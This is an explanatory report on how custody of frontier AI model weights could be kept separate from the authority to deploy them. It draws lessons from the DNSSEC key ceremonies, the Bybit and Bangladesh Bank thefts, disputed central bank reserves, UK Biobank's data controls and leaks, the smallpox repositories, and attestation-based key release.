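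ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the root key at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The key is inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the key. About four times a year, ICANN staff and outsiders meet at one of the sites to use the key.

| Participant | Contribution | What they cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
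| Ceremony administrator, from ICANN's staff | Follows a published script and operates the signing device | Open the safes or activate the device |
| Two safe controllers, from ICANN's staff | One opens the safe with the signing devices, the other the safe with the activation cards | Open the locked boxes around the cards |
| Crypto officers, seven outside volunteers for each site | Bring metal keys to the boxes, and at least three must take part | Enter the site or reach the signing device |
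| Internal witness, from ICANN's staff | Records each step and any departure from the script | Use the key |
| Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone | Supplies its own working keys for signature | Use the root key |

The officers come from several countries and do not work for ICANN or Verisign. Their metal keys are useless anywhere else, so a dishonest officer could not carry off anything of value. ICANN has the building, the devices and the cards. It could presumably have the boxes drilled open, but seals and cameras would make this hard to hide, and ICANN streams the ceremonies publicly online. A separate group of seven volunteers was set up to hold recovery cards, five of which could restore the root key from a backup.

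The root key signs Verisign's working keys rather than every DNS record, and Verisign then uses those keys every day for about three months. Before the signing, the administrator displays a fingerprint of Verisign's request (a short code computed from the file), and a Verisign representative confirms that it matches the company's own copy. This lets everyone in the room check that the device is about to sign the right file.

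In February 2020 the lock on one of the El Segundo safes failed the day before a ceremony. ICANN postponed the ceremony by four days while locksmiths got the safe open. Internet users noticed nothing, because the signatures from the previous ceremony were valid for weeks more. This spare time makes a strict quorum tolerable, and a model's authorizers could create the same margin by renewing permissions well before they expire.

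Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers from traveling. Several of them sent their box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags, and staff used the keys while the officers watched by video. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. The decision was sensible, but ICANN's staff briefly had everything they needed to use the root key. Although the officers could still see a misuse, they could no longer prevent one.

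The ceremonies are good evidence that a quorum can work for many years, at least for a key with one narrow use, a predictable schedule and no commercial pressure to use it more often.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit had kept the money in a wallet that required several authorized people to sign each transfer. Each signer had a complete key rather than a share of one key, but the wallet served the same purpose as a threshold scheme.

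The thieves did not need to steal any of those keys:

1. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare transactions, and altered the code that the website sent to Bybit's signers.
2. The signers saw a routine transfer from the reserve wallet to another of Bybit's wallets.
3. The altered code sent their signing devices a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one that the thieves controlled.
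4. The devices showed technical data that the signers could not readily interpret, and enough of them approved it.
5. The thieves emptied the wallet.

Every signature on the Bybit transaction was genuine. The signers were different people with different keys, but they all relied on the same website to tell them what they were signing, so they all made the same mistake. A fourth or fifth signer using that website would probably have approved the transaction too. Bybit would have gained more from one signer who decoded the transaction with separate software on a separate computer.

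The fingerprint check in the DNSSEC ceremony guards against a simple substitution of this kind, because Verisign compares the request with its own copy. An authorizer of a frontier model could likewise compare the fingerprint of the weights awaiting release with that of the weights testers examined. A match would prove that the files are identical, but not that the tests were good or that a custodian who asked to run the model for customer service would use it only for that.

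## What happens when one country's central bank reserves are held by another?

Bybit's signers approved a theft because a website misled them about what they were signing. A custodian of another country's reserves can usually tell what an instruction says, but has to decide whether the sender is entitled to give it. Central banks have kept accounts for each other for more than a century. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed to do so on May 3, 1917, as Potter recounts in *The Federal Reserve and central bank cooperation*.

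### What the custodian checks

A central bank keeps reserves of foreign currency, bonds and gold to support its own currency and pay for imports in a crisis. It may need to sell them fast, so it stores many of them where the buyers are. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York serves more than 200 account holders, according to its brochure *Central Bank International Account Services*. The Bank of England stores gold for other central banks, and Euroclear, a Belgian company, holds securities for banks and governments. When an owner sells gold in London, the Bank of England can reassign the bars in its ledger without moving them.

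An older compliance manual that the New York Fed has since released, with many passages blacked out, describes the routine:

1. Before opening an account, the customer supplies the law that created it and a list of people who may sign for it. The two sides also agree on how to authenticate messages.
2. To move an asset, the customer sends an instruction, usually through SWIFT, the banks' shared messaging network. Authentication shows which institution's system sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way.
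3. Software compares the parties to the payment with US sanctions lists. Staff also hold some payments from the riskiest accounts until they have looked into them.
4. On the next business day, analysts review the riskier accounts for payments that do not look like central bank business.

The custodian does not have to judge whether a payment is wise, or whether the official who ordered it followed the central bank's own rules. This leaves authority over the reserves with their owner, because a custodian that demanded good reasons for every payment would have a veto over another country's monetary policy.

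A foreign government sometimes names several people who may instruct the New York Fed only jointly, which is a form of the two-person rule. The manual advises staff to seek a less restrictive arrangement where possible, because joint authority can limit the bank's ability to do business. A custodian of model weights that earned money from each use would have an even stronger reason to prefer that one person could authorize use alone.

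Custody also lets the host country see activity in the accounts it holds. Gulf Times' *How the Fed serves US foreign intelligence* describes a confidentiality exception that has let US officials learn about money moving through foreign central banks' accounts at the Fed. The US government has used this information to monitor sanctions and terrorist financing.

### Thirty-five forged instructions

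On February 4, 2016, thieves who had hacked into the computer network of Bangladesh's central bank used its SWIFT connection to send the New York Fed 35 payment instructions totaling $951 million. Reuters later reported that the New York Fed rejected the first versions because they did not name the intermediary banks. The thieves corrected the format and sent them again the same day.

| What happened | Instructions | Amount |
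|---|---|---|
| The New York Fed blocked the payment | 30 | $850 million |
| The money reached Sri Lanka, and a bank there returned it | 1 | $20 million |
| The money reached accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |

The New York Fed said SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the instructions and that nobody had broken into the Fed's own systems, according to Fortune's *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). Both statements can be true. The weakness is that authentication proved only that the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's system, not that anyone at the bank wanted the payments.

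Luck did much to limit the loss. By Reuters' account, the New York Fed stopped the 30 payments partly because the address of a Philippine bank contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The filter was meant to detect sanctioned parties and caught the theft by chance. The Sri Lankan payment failed because the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fundation" and two banks further along the chain asked Bangladesh about it, as The Daily Star recounts in *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. The New York Fed marked the five payments it let through for "due diligence review" only after it had cleared them, Fortune (2016) reported.

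The New York Fed asked Bangladesh Bank about "doubtful" instructions on the day of the theft. But it asked over SWIFT, and a printer fault at Bangladesh Bank delayed the discovery, according to Financial Advisor's *New York Fed Had Major Lapse in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. Few staff were at work because Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh. By Saturday, when they understood what had happened, the weekend had begun in New York. Much of the $81 million disappeared through casinos in Manila, and Bangladesh has recovered only a fraction of the total.

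Bangladesh Bank accused the New York Fed of "a major lapse". The complaint has some force, since a sudden run of large payments to private accounts was odd for a central bank. But Bangladesh Bank had let thieves into the system it used to send payment instructions, and a custodian that questioned every authenticated message would be hard to use in a crisis. The simplest remedy would have been a telephone call. A custodian of weights who receives an unusual request should likewise confirm it through a channel that the sender's computers do not control, and wait for the answer before acting.

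### Two boards for one account

The Bank of England has refused to release about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold since early 2019. Two boards each claimed to be the lawful management of Venezuela's central bank and gave instructions, none of which were forged.

President Nicolás Maduro had appointed one board. Juan Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, had appointed the other after the assembly declared him interim president on the ground that Maduro's 2018 re-election was fraudulent. The British government recognized Guaidó in February 2019. Venezuela's highest court, which sided with Maduro, ruled that the law behind Guaidó's appointments was void.

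The UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) settled most of the legal question in December 2021, in three steps:

- Under the "one voice" principle, British courts must accept the government's statement about who is a foreign head of state. The government had named Guaidó, so for a British court Maduro was not president for any purpose, even though he ran the country.
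- Under the "act of state" doctrine, British courts do not question what a foreign state's executive does on its own territory. Guaidó's appointments to the board were acts of that kind, so the Maduro board could not attack them in London.
- The doctrine does not cover foreign court judgments, so the Venezuelan rulings against Guaidó might still have counted. But a British court could not give effect to a ruling that depended on Guaidó not being president. The Supreme Court sent this last point back to the Commercial Court.

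In 2022 the Commercial Court refused to recognize the Venezuelan rulings. Fountain Court's *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022) reports that the court gave the losing side permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2023, after the opposition's legislators had dissolved Guaidó's interim government. The winning board had the right to instruct the Bank of England on behalf of a president who no longer claimed the office, and the gold stayed in the Bank's vault.

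Venezuela's gold was still at the Bank of England after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. In September the *Financial Times* reported that interim president Delcy Rodríguez's government and the opposition were close to a deal to move the gold, then worth about $4 billion, to the New York Fed. Her government would control the gold and could borrow against it, but not sell it immediately. The Bank of England replied that it could not act without a further court order on who had authority over the account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*. In late October Rodríguez demanded the gold's immediate return and called its retention a "robbery", Perfil reported in *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas* (2026). A month later a senior British official was due in Caracas to discuss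 the gold, but the court ruling still kept it from the government, according to Rojas (2026), in *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro*.

The British government's statement about Guaidó decided which board the courts would accept, although a foreign office spokesperson said in September, correctly in formal terms, that the government was "not a party" to the case. American law reaches a similar result more openly. Under section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, the secretary of state can certify who controls a foreign state's account, and the New York Fed may safely follow that person's instructions. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified Guaidó's authority over Venezuelan accounts in January 2019, within days of recognizing him. The London case took years and gave both boards a hearing, but in both countries the custodian's own government decided who could direct the reserves.

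The Bank of England was probably right not to choose between the claimants itself, since a custodian that pays the wrong one may have to pay again. A host of model weights could easily face the same problem. During OpenAI's boardroom crisis in November 2023, a cloud company might have received contradictory orders from people who each had a plausible claim to speak for OpenAI. A custody contract can specify which court or official settles such a dispute and whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

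### Half of Afghanistan's reserves

When the Taliban took Kabul on August 15, 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the New York Fed. Authentication could not have protected the money, because the Taliban now controlled the central bank's building, its computers and many of its staff, and could have sent a genuine payment instruction. The United States froze the account within days.

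In February 2022 President Biden ordered American banks to move the assets of Afghanistan's central bank into one blocked account at the New York Fed. He set aside $3.5 billion for the benefit of the Afghan people and left the rest blocked while families of victims of the September 11 attacks, who had won court judgments against the Taliban, tried to claim it. A federal judge ruled against the families in February 2023. Giving the central bank's money to the Taliban's creditors would have meant treating the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, and the judge held that a court had no power to do that.

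The $3.5 billion went to a new foundation in Switzerland, the Fund for the Afghan People, which keeps its money at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its four trustees are an American official, a Swiss official and two Afghan economists, and they must agree unanimously before it pays anything out. This arrangement separates custody from authority more carefully than the original account did. The fund has also been very cautious, and by the end of 2024 it had grown to nearly $4 billion without spending anything on projects for Afghans.

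Defenders of the freeze can point out that the alternative was to hand $7 billion to an armed movement that had just overthrown the government. Critics reply that Afghan households and businesses depended on those reserves through their own banks, which ran short of cash during a famine-like winter. Both are right about the facts. It is more awkward for a custody arrangement that the United States not only stopped the account holder but also decided where half the money should go. The New York Fed's manual calls such an order a "directive license". It directs the bank to transfer blocked assets to a particular beneficiary, which makes it a command rather than a veto.

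### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned transactions with the reserves of Russia's central bank. It did so because the reserves were Russia's, not because of any doubt about who ran the bank. Russia still owns the assets but cannot move them.

Most of Russia's frozen central bank reserves are at Euroclear, which held around €204 billion at the end of September 2026, according to ABC News' *EU proposes fresh $49 billion loan for Ukraine as war costs mount* (2026). As the bonds Russia held matured, the issuers repaid them in cash. Euroclear could not pass the cash on, so it invested the money and earned interest that it did not owe to Russia. In 2024 the EU began sending most of the resulting profit to Ukraine. Euroclear estimates that it has paid the EU about €8 billion.

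EU governments have argued ever since about whether to go further and lend Ukraine the assets themselves. For its first years the freeze needed unanimous renewal every six months, so one government could have ended it, but in December 2025 the EU made it indefinite by a majority vote. Later that month Belgium blocked the loan, and EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Lending the assets was "back on the table" by August 2026, according to Euronews' *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets* (2026). But on November 18 the European Commission proposed borrowing another €45 billion, with interest from the frozen assets helping to pay for the loans.

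Supporters of using the principal argue that Russia caused the damage and should pay for the repairs. Belgium hesitates because Euroclear would owe money it no longer had if the EU took the principal and a court elsewhere held that Euroclear still owed it to Russia. *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (Москва 24, 2026) reports that Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November 2026 that handing over about €185 billion, more than 80% of the company's balance sheet, could bankrupt it.

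Russia is already trying to create such a debt. Its central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow, and Euroclear sued the central bank in Belgium to block any judgment from Moscow, as Российская газета reported in *Что известно об иске бельгийского депозитария Euroclear к Банку России* (2026). In July the EU adopted a regulation that makes it possible to bar Russian parties from seeking recognition of Russian judgments. The central bank challenged the regulation before an EU court in September, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). A custodian that does business in two countries hostile to each other may have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and a cloud company with data centers in both would face much the same problem.

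The law gives the owner some protection. Belgium's Council of State annulled the treasury's refusal to release the assets of a different Russian institution, BCS Bank, because officials had unlawfully delegated the decision, as Герцен notes in *ЦБ оспорил в суде ЕС ограничения на признание решений российских судов*. But courts rarely deny that a government has power over assets on its territory, and mostly review how it uses that power.

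### Bringing the gold home

Foreign custody kept Afghanistan's reserves from the armed group that captured its central bank. It helped only partly in Bangladesh, because the thieves could issue instructions in the owner's name. The only protections against the custodian's government were law and the host country's concern for its reputation. The choice of host therefore matters as much for weights as for gold. Two of Anthropic's models, for example, went offline because of one letter from the US Commerce Department.

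Some owners now keep more of their gold themselves. Between 2013 and 2017, Germany's central bank moved 300 tonnes from New York and 374 tonnes from Paris to Frankfurt, though it left more than 1,200 tonnes in New York. Poland flew about 100 tonnes home from London in 2019. Fear of a freeze was one motive, but German politicians also wanted to reassure the public that the bars existed. Doubts about the United States as a host have grown. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Trump policy uncertainty hangs over New York Fed conference*, reported that President Trump's tariffs and efforts to control the Federal Reserve's board had increased scrutiny of the dollar.

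Venezuela also brought gold home. President Hugo Chávez moved about 160 tonnes back to Caracas in 2011 and 2012, out of reach of foreign courts, and over the following decade the government sold most of the country's gold. The bars in London went unsold because Maduro could not get at them. Whether that counts as protection or confiscation depends on who speaks for Venezuela, which was the issue in the litigation. Bringing a model's weights home usually ends the separation between custody and the authority to deploy.

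### Frozen gold and frozen weights

A freeze works on gold because a bar in London cannot also be in Caracas. It is clear what the owner has lost, and the owner cannot spend the gold during the legal dispute. If a host government froze a developer's weights in one data center, the developer could keep using a copy in another country. Foreign custody is therefore less threatening to developers than to central banks, but a freeze is also much less useful to an authorizer, who would have to find every readable copy.

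Holding model weights also tempts a host in different ways than holding reserves does. The Bank of England gains nothing by looking at Venezuela's gold, and the EU could divert the interest on Russia's reserves only through public legislation and payments that Euroclear records. But a government that seized a readable copy of a model could run it in secret during the legal dispute.

A long freeze would also reduce the value of model weights more than that of gold. Venezuela's gold roughly doubled in value between the Supreme Court's judgment and the autumn of 2026, so whoever finally wins will have lost years of use but not the asset. A frontier model locked up for as long would be obsolete by the time it was returned.

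## How do biobanks and smallpox repositories control the use of what they hold?

A biobank stores biological samples and health data for research. Unlike gold in a vault, this collection is useful only if outsiders work with it, so the biobank's staff must judge a steady stream of requests. UK Biobank both keeps its collection and decides who may use it. For smallpox, these roles are more separate. The United States and Russia keep the virus, and the World Health Organization (WHO) approves research on it.

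### How UK Biobank judges a request

UK Biobank is a charity that recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened to researchers in 2012. The volunteers consented to research, gave samples, answered questions and let the charity follow their health records. Under its *Access Procedures* (2022), the charity, not the volunteers, owns the samples and the database, and it normally makes no claim on what researchers invent with them.

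A request for data goes through four stages:

1. The researcher registers with a CV and a list of publications. Staff check that the person is a genuine researcher and works at the institution named.
2. The researcher describes the project, names everyone working on it and selects the data. A proposal to study "anything about everything" fails, but a broad question without a specific hypothesis is acceptable.
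3. Staff decide whether the project is feasible and is health-related research in the public interest. They apply the same test to a British university and a foreign drug company, and they don't second-guess the science unless it looks untenable, absurd or unethical.
4. The researcher's institution pays a fee and signs a contract.

Staff can approve an ordinary data request on their own and list it for the Access Committee. They must send a request to the committee if they want to refuse it or if it raises a new or contentious issue. This makes approving easier than refusing, which suits a charity whose stated aim is to maximize access. An authorizer of frontier models would want a rule that makes refusing easier.

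Requests for physical samples always go to the committee because the supply of blood is limited. Requests for data get a lighter review, even though leaked data can be copied without limit, whereas using up a blood sample harms nobody.

An applicant who is refused is given reasons and has three months to ask for reconsideration. If the application is refused again, the applicant normally can't submit the same proposal for a year.

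UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) binds the institution, which is responsible for what its researchers do. Researchers may use the data only for the approved project, and may not share or sell it or try to identify a participant. The institution must report a suspected security incident within 24 hours. If the institution breaks these rules, UK Biobank can end the agreement immediately and demand that it return or destroy the data. UK Biobank can also suspend access if an annual report is overdue. These penalties matter much less to someone who already has a copy and wants to sell it than to a university that wants to keep using the data.

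### Whose committee is it?

UK Biobank has both custody of its collection and the authority to decide who may use it. Its Access Committee is part of its Board. A Board member chairs the committee, which refers any decision that is not unanimous to the full Board. The committee may include outsiders, and ethicists from the University of Oxford attend its meetings. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, a public research ethics committee has approved the biobank as a whole, but the biobank itself grants access to each researcher.

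If a committee were independent, the holder could not appoint or dismiss its members or overrule its refusals. Two other British collections meet this standard only in part. NIHR BioResource also sends applications to a group representing its participants, and calls that group's review "very important" to the final decision, which is less than a veto. Under Breast Cancer Now's *Access Committee terms of reference* (2026), reviewers decide by majority on requests for tissue, but the committee's chair and a charity representative can override reviewers' concerns if they consider the risk low. Such a clause would largely cancel an AI authorizer's veto, because a developer eager to deploy will usually consider the risk low.

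A holder that runs its own committee can also limit what critics see. In *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential says that UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, invited it to examine the charity's processes in 2023 and then withdrew cooperation, so it had to work from the public website.

Access committees of this kind judge requests from outside. One that reviewed a frontier model's customers would leave internal deployment untouched.

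### From sending copies to hosting the work

For its first 12 years, UK Biobank let approved researchers download copies of its data with names and other direct identifiers removed, and those on more than 4,000 projects did. The contract required institutions to delete their copies when the project ended, usually after three years, but UK Biobank could not check whether they had. In a report by a committee of its Board, UK Biobank (2026) disclosed that about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deletion. Even a confirmation would not prove much, since an institution can delete one copy and overlook another.

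In 2021 UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform to all approved researchers. They log in to computers in London, run their own code on the data there and take away only the results. UK Biobank originally chose this arrangement because the genome sequences of 500,000 people fill petabytes (thousands of terabytes) and were impractical to send. Model weights are far smaller, so their size does not protect them in the same way.

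In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all its data and marked its files as non-downloadable. Existing projects could keep their copies until their agreements ended, and about 200 institutions received exemptions. Some medical imaging researchers, for example, had objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

AI developers do much the same when they serve a model through an interface. In both cases, people may be able to take out protected material in the outputs. UK Biobank had to let researchers download files they had created, because journals require results. Its platform had no automatic way to distinguish results, such as a table of average blood pressures, from the data itself, such as a table with one row per participant. The charity's 2022 procedures had already warned researchers not to make a trivial change to a genome sequence, such as adding a zero,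 so that it would count as their own work.

### The leaks of 2026

Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and some have posted UK Biobank participants' data along with it on GitHub, a website for sharing software. In March 2026, the *Guardian* found dozens of these exposures, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, a privacy researcher who posts as Cynddl counted 110 takedown notices from UK Biobank, covering 197 code repositories by 170 developers.

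Collins (2026) told participants that in 14 years UK Biobank had found no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". This is somewhat reassuring, but the charity might not find out if someone secretly matched a record to a name. A committee of its Board later found that research on the risk of re-identification lacked hard evidence.

The more serious breach was deliberate. On April 14 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff checked more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' records, including one covering all 500,000 people.

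The hospitals involved gave UK Biobank explanations that it could not verify. The Second Xiangya Hospital said a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and Tongji Hospital said a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The third case remained unclear because a screenshot in the listing matched one hospital's project and the dataset matched another's. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified the data and then exported them, which the platform allowed because it treated the altered files as results.

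Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The charity banned four hospitals. On April 23, it closed the platform to everyone at the British government's request and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. By May 22, 158 participants had confirmed they were withdrawing, about 1 in 2,700 of those the charity could contact.

An independent expert who reviewed the response said UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip-off. The biobank was already paying a company to search the internet for leaked data, but none of its controls had detected the listings.

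Hosting did give UK Biobank a new power to stop all work on the platform in a morning, whereas it is still trying to get older copies deleted. The closure hurt people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom warned that they would miss thesis deadlines. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads of results and only for institutions that had met their obligations on training, reports and deletion. The University of Manchester, in *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), invited researchers to a meeting on December 16 to hear about the "staged reopening".

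The missing safeguard is an "airlock", a check on every file before it leaves. UK Biobank estimates that doing this by hand for all its users would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to start with a small manual service and automate the checks in 2027.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the end of downloads the most important change, because it fixes a weakness "built on trust". That is right for future copies, but ending downloads doesn't affect the copies users already have, and until the airlock works, releasing files still depends on trusting users. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes more broadly that oversight has to continue after approval, with an institution accountable for what later happens to the data.

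### The Five Safes

British data holders often judge requests with the "Five Safes", a framework that began with four tests at the Office for National Statistics in 2003. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care published new guidance for genetic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which focuses on the same framework, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

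Suppose a university team wants to know whether people who sleep less than six hours a night are more likely to develop heart failure.

| Test | What reviewers ask | How the sleep study might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Could the records identify someone? | The team gets ages, sleep habits and diagnoses under code numbers, without names or addresses |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use? | The study concerns health and could benefit the public |
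| Safe people | Can the holder trust these users? | Each researcher registers, completes training and uses a personal login |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent misuse? | The team works on the platform and cannot download the records |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal someone? | Heart failure rates for large groups may leave, but figures for a group of two people may not |

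UK Biobank says it follows this framework, but for years it met two of the tests mainly on paper. For a safe setting, it relied on a contract requiring institutions to keep their copies secure. For safe outputs, it reviewed researchers' publications, after the data had already left UK Biobank. In April 2026 someone used a borrowed login to get past the test for people, and there was no check on the outputs.

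The same questions work for an AI model. A reviewer can ask which version a hospital wants, for what purpose, who will use it, where it will run and which outputs may leave. Outputs are the hardest to judge. A clerk can see that a table has one row per patient, but a program that tests a hospital's network for flaws may look exactly like one that attacks it. Outputs that look harmless individually can also be harmful together. In distillation, for example, a customer trains a new model on another model's answers and so copies much of its ability without its weights.

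The Board committee at UK Biobank also warned that if researchers train an AI model on participants' records, someone may later be able to prompt the model to reproduce those records. An airlock that screened only for spreadsheets would let the model's weights through.

### Two smallpox repositories

Smallpox comes closer to a real separation of custody from authority, because the body that authorizes use of the virus belongs to neither holder. In 1978, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. It persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two acknowledged holders remained: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose collection is now at Vector, a research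 center in Koltsovo, Siberia.

Scientists who want to use the live virus must first get the WHO's approval:

1. They send the WHO a proposal that explains why they need live smallpox virus and cannot use a related one.
2. Members of an international advisory committee, set up in 1999, assess whether the work is essential for public health.
3. The WHO approves or rejects the proposal.
4. The scientists report their results to the committee, and the WHO reports to the World Health Assembly, where its member states vote.

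The rules also bar any other laboratory from holding more than 20% of the virus's genetic material, and bar everyone from building the whole virus from scratch. Approved work has produced better tests and helped develop tecovirimat, which in 2018 became the first drug approved in the United States to treat smallpox.

WHO teams normally inspect each smallpox repository every two years. They look at containment, staff training, security and records of the stock, and the WHO publishes their findings. They visit by arrangement and see only the declared repository, with no right to search the rest of the country.

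### Destruction, postponed

The two repositories were supposed to be temporary. The WHO planned to have the stocks destroyed by the end of 1993, then by June 1995, then by June 1999. In 1999 the Assembly let the holders keep the stocks until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it dropped the deadline. It has since reaffirmed the goal of destroying them but has not set a new date.

Supporters of destruction argue that an accident or theft could bring back a disease that killed about three in ten people who caught it. Scientists have already recorded the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the essential research is complete. Supporters of retention answer that someone may have a secret stock or build the virus, and that new drugs and vaccines need testing against the real virus. Their argument has grown stronger, because by 2017 a Canadian team had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces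 of DNA ordered by mail.

Each delay in destroying the smallpox stocks had a respectable reason. But the United States and Russia, which hold the stocks, had an interest in delay, and a laboratory with a rare virus can always propose another useful experiment. A developer asked to delete a dangerous model would also have an interest in delay. The practical remedy is to make permission expire unless the authorizer renews it, though this works only if the authorizer can enforce the expiry.

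### Six vials in a cold room

On July 1, 2014, staff clearing a cold room in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six sealed glass vials labeled as smallpox. They were among more than 300 vials of biological material, apparently from the 1950s. The CDC found smallpox DNA in all six and grew live virus from two. It destroyed the vials in 2015 while WHO representatives watched.

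For three decades, the United States had told the world that its only smallpox stock was in Atlanta. It apparently believed this, since nobody had any evident reason to hide the vials outside Atlanta. An inspector could have checked every freezer in Atlanta against its records and found nothing wrong. Inspecting a declared site can confirm that its contents match the records, but not that the records cover everything the holder has.

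### If a holder disobeyed

The WHO could do little if the United States or Russia ignored it. The World Health Assembly's resolutions on smallpox are political commitments without penalties, and the WHO neither controls the freezers nor has a force to send. It could publicize the violation and rally other governments, but either country can veto action by the United Nations Security Council.

Russia tested these limits mildly in 1994, when it moved its collection from Moscow to Koltsovo before the WHO had accepted the new site. A far more serious breach may have occurred in the 1980s, when Moscow was one of the two authorized repositories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union produced smallpox by the ton as a weapon during that decade. If he is right, an official custodian ran a secret weapons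 program for years without the WHO detecting it.

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO a year later. It can still submit proposals and admit inspectors from outside the organization, but it would do so voluntarily. The United States and Russia, which hold the official smallpox stocks, both have some reason to keep cooperating, because each wants to know what the other is doing and to avoid blame if the disease returns.

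### What carries over to models

Unlike nuclear weapons, UK Biobank offers a precedent for controlling routine use. It approves a project once, and the researchers can then run thousands of analyses without asking again. The party authorized to deploy an AI model could similarly approve a customer, a purpose and a period, and leave individual requests to automated checks.

That restrains users but not the host. UK Biobank could shut out every researcher because it controlled the platform. The WHO controls neither smallpox repository, so it depends on the two governments that do to comply. A developer that hosts its own model is in the same position as those governments, even if an outside committee reviews its plans and inspects its data centers.

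Inspectors would also need a complete list of the copies of a model's weights. Six vials of smallpox went unnoticed in a government building for about sixty years, and an undeclared copy of the weights would be easier to make and harder to find. The developer would have to record every copy from the start of training, because nobody could reliably reconstruct the list later.

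## Can technology stop the holder of the weights from running the model?

An extra copy of a model's weights would matter much less if nobody could read it. Encryption makes a stored copy unreadable without the key. But a processor normally can't compute with encrypted numbers, so the machine that runs the model must first decrypt the weights, and the custodian usually owns that machine. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) explains that on an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system or the cloud company's administrative tools can read what is in memory.

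There are three technical ways to stop the holder of the weights from running the model. The hardware can hide the decrypted weights from the machine's owner, the chip can be designed to work only with permission, or the computer can calculate with weights that stay encrypted. Only the first is on sale for large models.

### Key release by attestation

In confidential computing, the processor sets aside an area of memory that the machine's administrators are not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also produce an attestation, which is a report of the hardware and software that is running, signed with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

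NVIDIA publishes a design that uses both features to let a developer run its model on a customer's machines without showing the customer the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence:

1. The developer packages the software that will run the model, signs it and encrypts the weights. It also writes a policy that lists which hardware and software may receive the key.
2. The machine's operator starts the package in protected memory. The encrypted weights can sit on an ordinary disk.
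3. A verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The machine returns signed reports on its main processor, its AI chips and its software, all tied to that nonce so that nobody can replay an old report.
4. The verifier compares the reports with the policy, and rejects unexpected software, unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the protected memory over a secure channel. If anything does not match, NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to refuse.
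6. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts answering requests.

The report on the software contains a fingerprint of the software. If a custodian added even one line of code to write the decrypted weights to a disk, the fingerprint would change and the custodian would not receive the key.

NVIDIA gives the key to a "key-release authority", which can be separate from both the developer and the operator of the machine. If a public authorizer took that role, the custodian would hold a terabyte of encrypted weights and the authorizer would hold the key, typically 32 bytes long, so neither could run the model alone. The custodian would also have a veto, because it could switch the machine off or refuse to start it. This closely resembles the permissive action link on a nuclear weapon, where the code permits a use that somebody else has to carry out.

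### Several key holders

A single key holder is an obvious target for thieves and for pressure, and NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not stop. Shamir's threshold scheme can divide the key so that, for example, at least three of five holders must agree. Each holder would check the attestation and send its share directly into the protected memory, where the approved software would combine the shares. Clipper's critics worried about the computer that reassembled the escrowed keys, but in this design the whole key would exist only in memory that no person could read, including the computer's owner.

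This would help only if the holders checked the attestation separately. If all five relied on one company's verification service, a single false result would get five approvals, much as one altered website deceived all of Bybit's signers.

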